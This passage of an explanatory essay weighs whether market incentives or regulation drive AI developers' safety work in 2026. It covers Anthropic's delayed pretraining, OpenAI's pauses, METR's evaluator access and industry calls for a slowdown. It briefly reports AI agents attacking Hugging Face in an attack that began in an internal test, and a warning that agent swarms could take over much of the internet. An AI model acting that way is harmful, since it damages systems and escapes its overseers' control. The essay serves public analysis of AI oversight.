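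### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's most expensive step was to put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Amodei said the company needed the time to improve security and alignment, but that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

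Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had left teams that train and run models to work on safety and related tasks, and that more than 100 others were moving. Small-scale research on new models continued. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

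Part of this work may have benefited Anthropic commercially by advertising Claude. To improve security, the company was replacing outside software with its own programs, which Claude had made faster to write. When Amodei mentioned this, shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

| What the developer delayed | For how long | Position on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
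| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Delayed until January or later |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | No date given | Paused |

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But he had argued in his September essay for slowing down by "an extra year or two", and six weeks is at most about 12 per cent of that.

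Rivals kept introducing new models. Freedom Bunker, a weak source, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Punto Informatico notes that Anthropic, like its competitors, had kept announcing more powerful models after the September essay.

Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. The company wants to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement, and to give people time to study each model first.

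Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long. Some of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new procedure, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's wait could grow. Still, it is rare for a company to state both what it will do alone and what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

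### Letting outsiders in

In September Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Anthropic began doing so within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as the first team. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

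Other evaluators have less freedom: SecureBio, which works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier asked for significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The normal commercial motive of keeping secrets from rivals worked directly against outside scrutiny here.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the developers for letting evaluators in but thinks they have not delivered all the access they promised. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

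Even a much larger team could only report what it found. INPO's nuclear inspectors had the backing of an insurer and a regulator, whereas METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop a training run. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly says in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that evaluations change little unless somebody has a duty to fix the faults they reveal.

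### Calls to slow down together

Some of the pressure on developers came from their own staff. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He left Anthropic before his stock options vested, and his posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety".

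Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's posts. He used the phrase "pacing the frontier", also the name of an open letter to which he linked, for slowing the growth of AI's abilities until safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was speeding up the construction of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in a way that would be catastrophic in a more capable system. His plan had three steps:

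1. Each frontier developer admits outside evaluators. Anthropic would do this whatever the others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Other AI leaders replied to the essay the same day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed two and a half hours after the essay appeared and also promised to admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

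AI company leaders did not all mean the same thing by slowing down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the July attack, which began in an internal test. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need the government's help. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for that help, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

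Governments offered little help at first. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### The accord and the standards body

Later in September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits that Gan expects will not change the race. It has no penalties, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment.

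In July, Hassabis had proposed a potentially stronger measure, an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself. The body would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, in talks that had begun before Coxon's resignation. Musk suggested that developers test one another's models before release, including those of leading Chinese companies.

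A testing body's influence would depend largely on what happened to a model that failed. If the body could hold the model back from release, it would have the power over its members that Responsible Care never used. If it only published test results, it would be closer to a crash-test programme, which works when buyers care about the result.

OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. In November Amodei went further and asked for a law that would let the authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that failed safety standards. Both proposals would make a voluntary practice mandatory across developers.

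### Two readings of the same events

Supporters of incentives can point out that OpenAI responded to its accident within weeks. It interrupted valuable research, delayed its next major model and accepted a continuing cost for monitoring, all without a common rule. The attack had made carelessness more expensive for OpenAI and had probably raised its estimate of the chance of something worse. These changes correspond to increases in *s* and *p* in the formula for the hypothetical $100m measure, and they gave the company more reason to invest in safety.

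The other reading starts from the fact that OpenAI saw warning signs before the attack but extended its monitoring to all the relevant work only afterwards. If developers act only after harm occurs, incentives will protect the public only from accidents small enough to learn from. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a guess, but a developer that waited for an accident on that scale before improving its containment would be acting too late.

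Anthropic's behaviour doesn't quite fit this second reading. It had disclosed its own breaches, but it says no incident prompted the November delay. In September, Amodei had urged all developers to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to them. One company's accident may therefore have made another more careful, as one would expect if developers share a reputation or learn from each other's mistakes.

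Two developers slowed down alone for weeks, but when they talked about slowing down more, they asked for a common rule. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that slowing down alone would sacrifice some. By November he was arguing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also wanted to keep liability but rejected the view that it would be enough.

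Amodei still sees some role for market incentives. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is plausible, and Altman's quick promise on evaluators shows that an idea can spread fast. But admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller burden than a delay of several months, and no rival is known to have matched Anthropic's delay by the end of November.

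The optimistic reading is better for containment and monitoring, because the developers paid for both soon after the danger became obvious. The pessimistic reading is stronger for long delays, although nobody has yet tested it fully, because no developer has faced an accident bad enough to justify stopping for a year.

### Fear, staff, shares and conscience

Several other motives could explain the same behaviour, and some of them would leave less credit for the market.

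Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen. Lawmakers had responded to the summer's incidents with proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Lieu). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. The threat of a law is a legal incentive even if the law never passes. This threat explains the September statements better than it explains the first pause, which OpenAI began soon after the attack, well before the political alarm of September.

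Political pressure continued after the elections. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's November proposal by promoting a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. According to Punto Informatico, the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more willing to pass an AI law, though Trump could veto it.

Staff pressure is a market incentive, because companies compete for a small number of researchers and a well-publicised resignation can cost them money. But Coxon's resignation cannot explain OpenAI's August measures, which came before he left. Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's posts, but its detailed three-step plan probably took longer than that to prepare.

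Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down. A general slowdown could help it keep that lead. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also notes the tension between warning about a technology and raising money to build it. But a company that wanted only a higher share price would have had little reason to delay its next model. Amodei appeared at the Nasdaq ahead of the offering on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later.

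Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He may have had other reasons for waiting. If he meant it, he expected public shareholders to make safety work harder, which counts against the claim that economic incentives alone will make developers adopt safety infrastructure.

Anthropic may have delayed out of sincere concern. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi doubts that the company would recognise that moment. Outsiders cannot check its motive, but Anthropic did take the longest delay of the year without claiming that an accident had forced it. If conscience was the reason, the public was relying on the character of one company's leaders, which should be unnecessary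 under the strong version of the claim about incentives.
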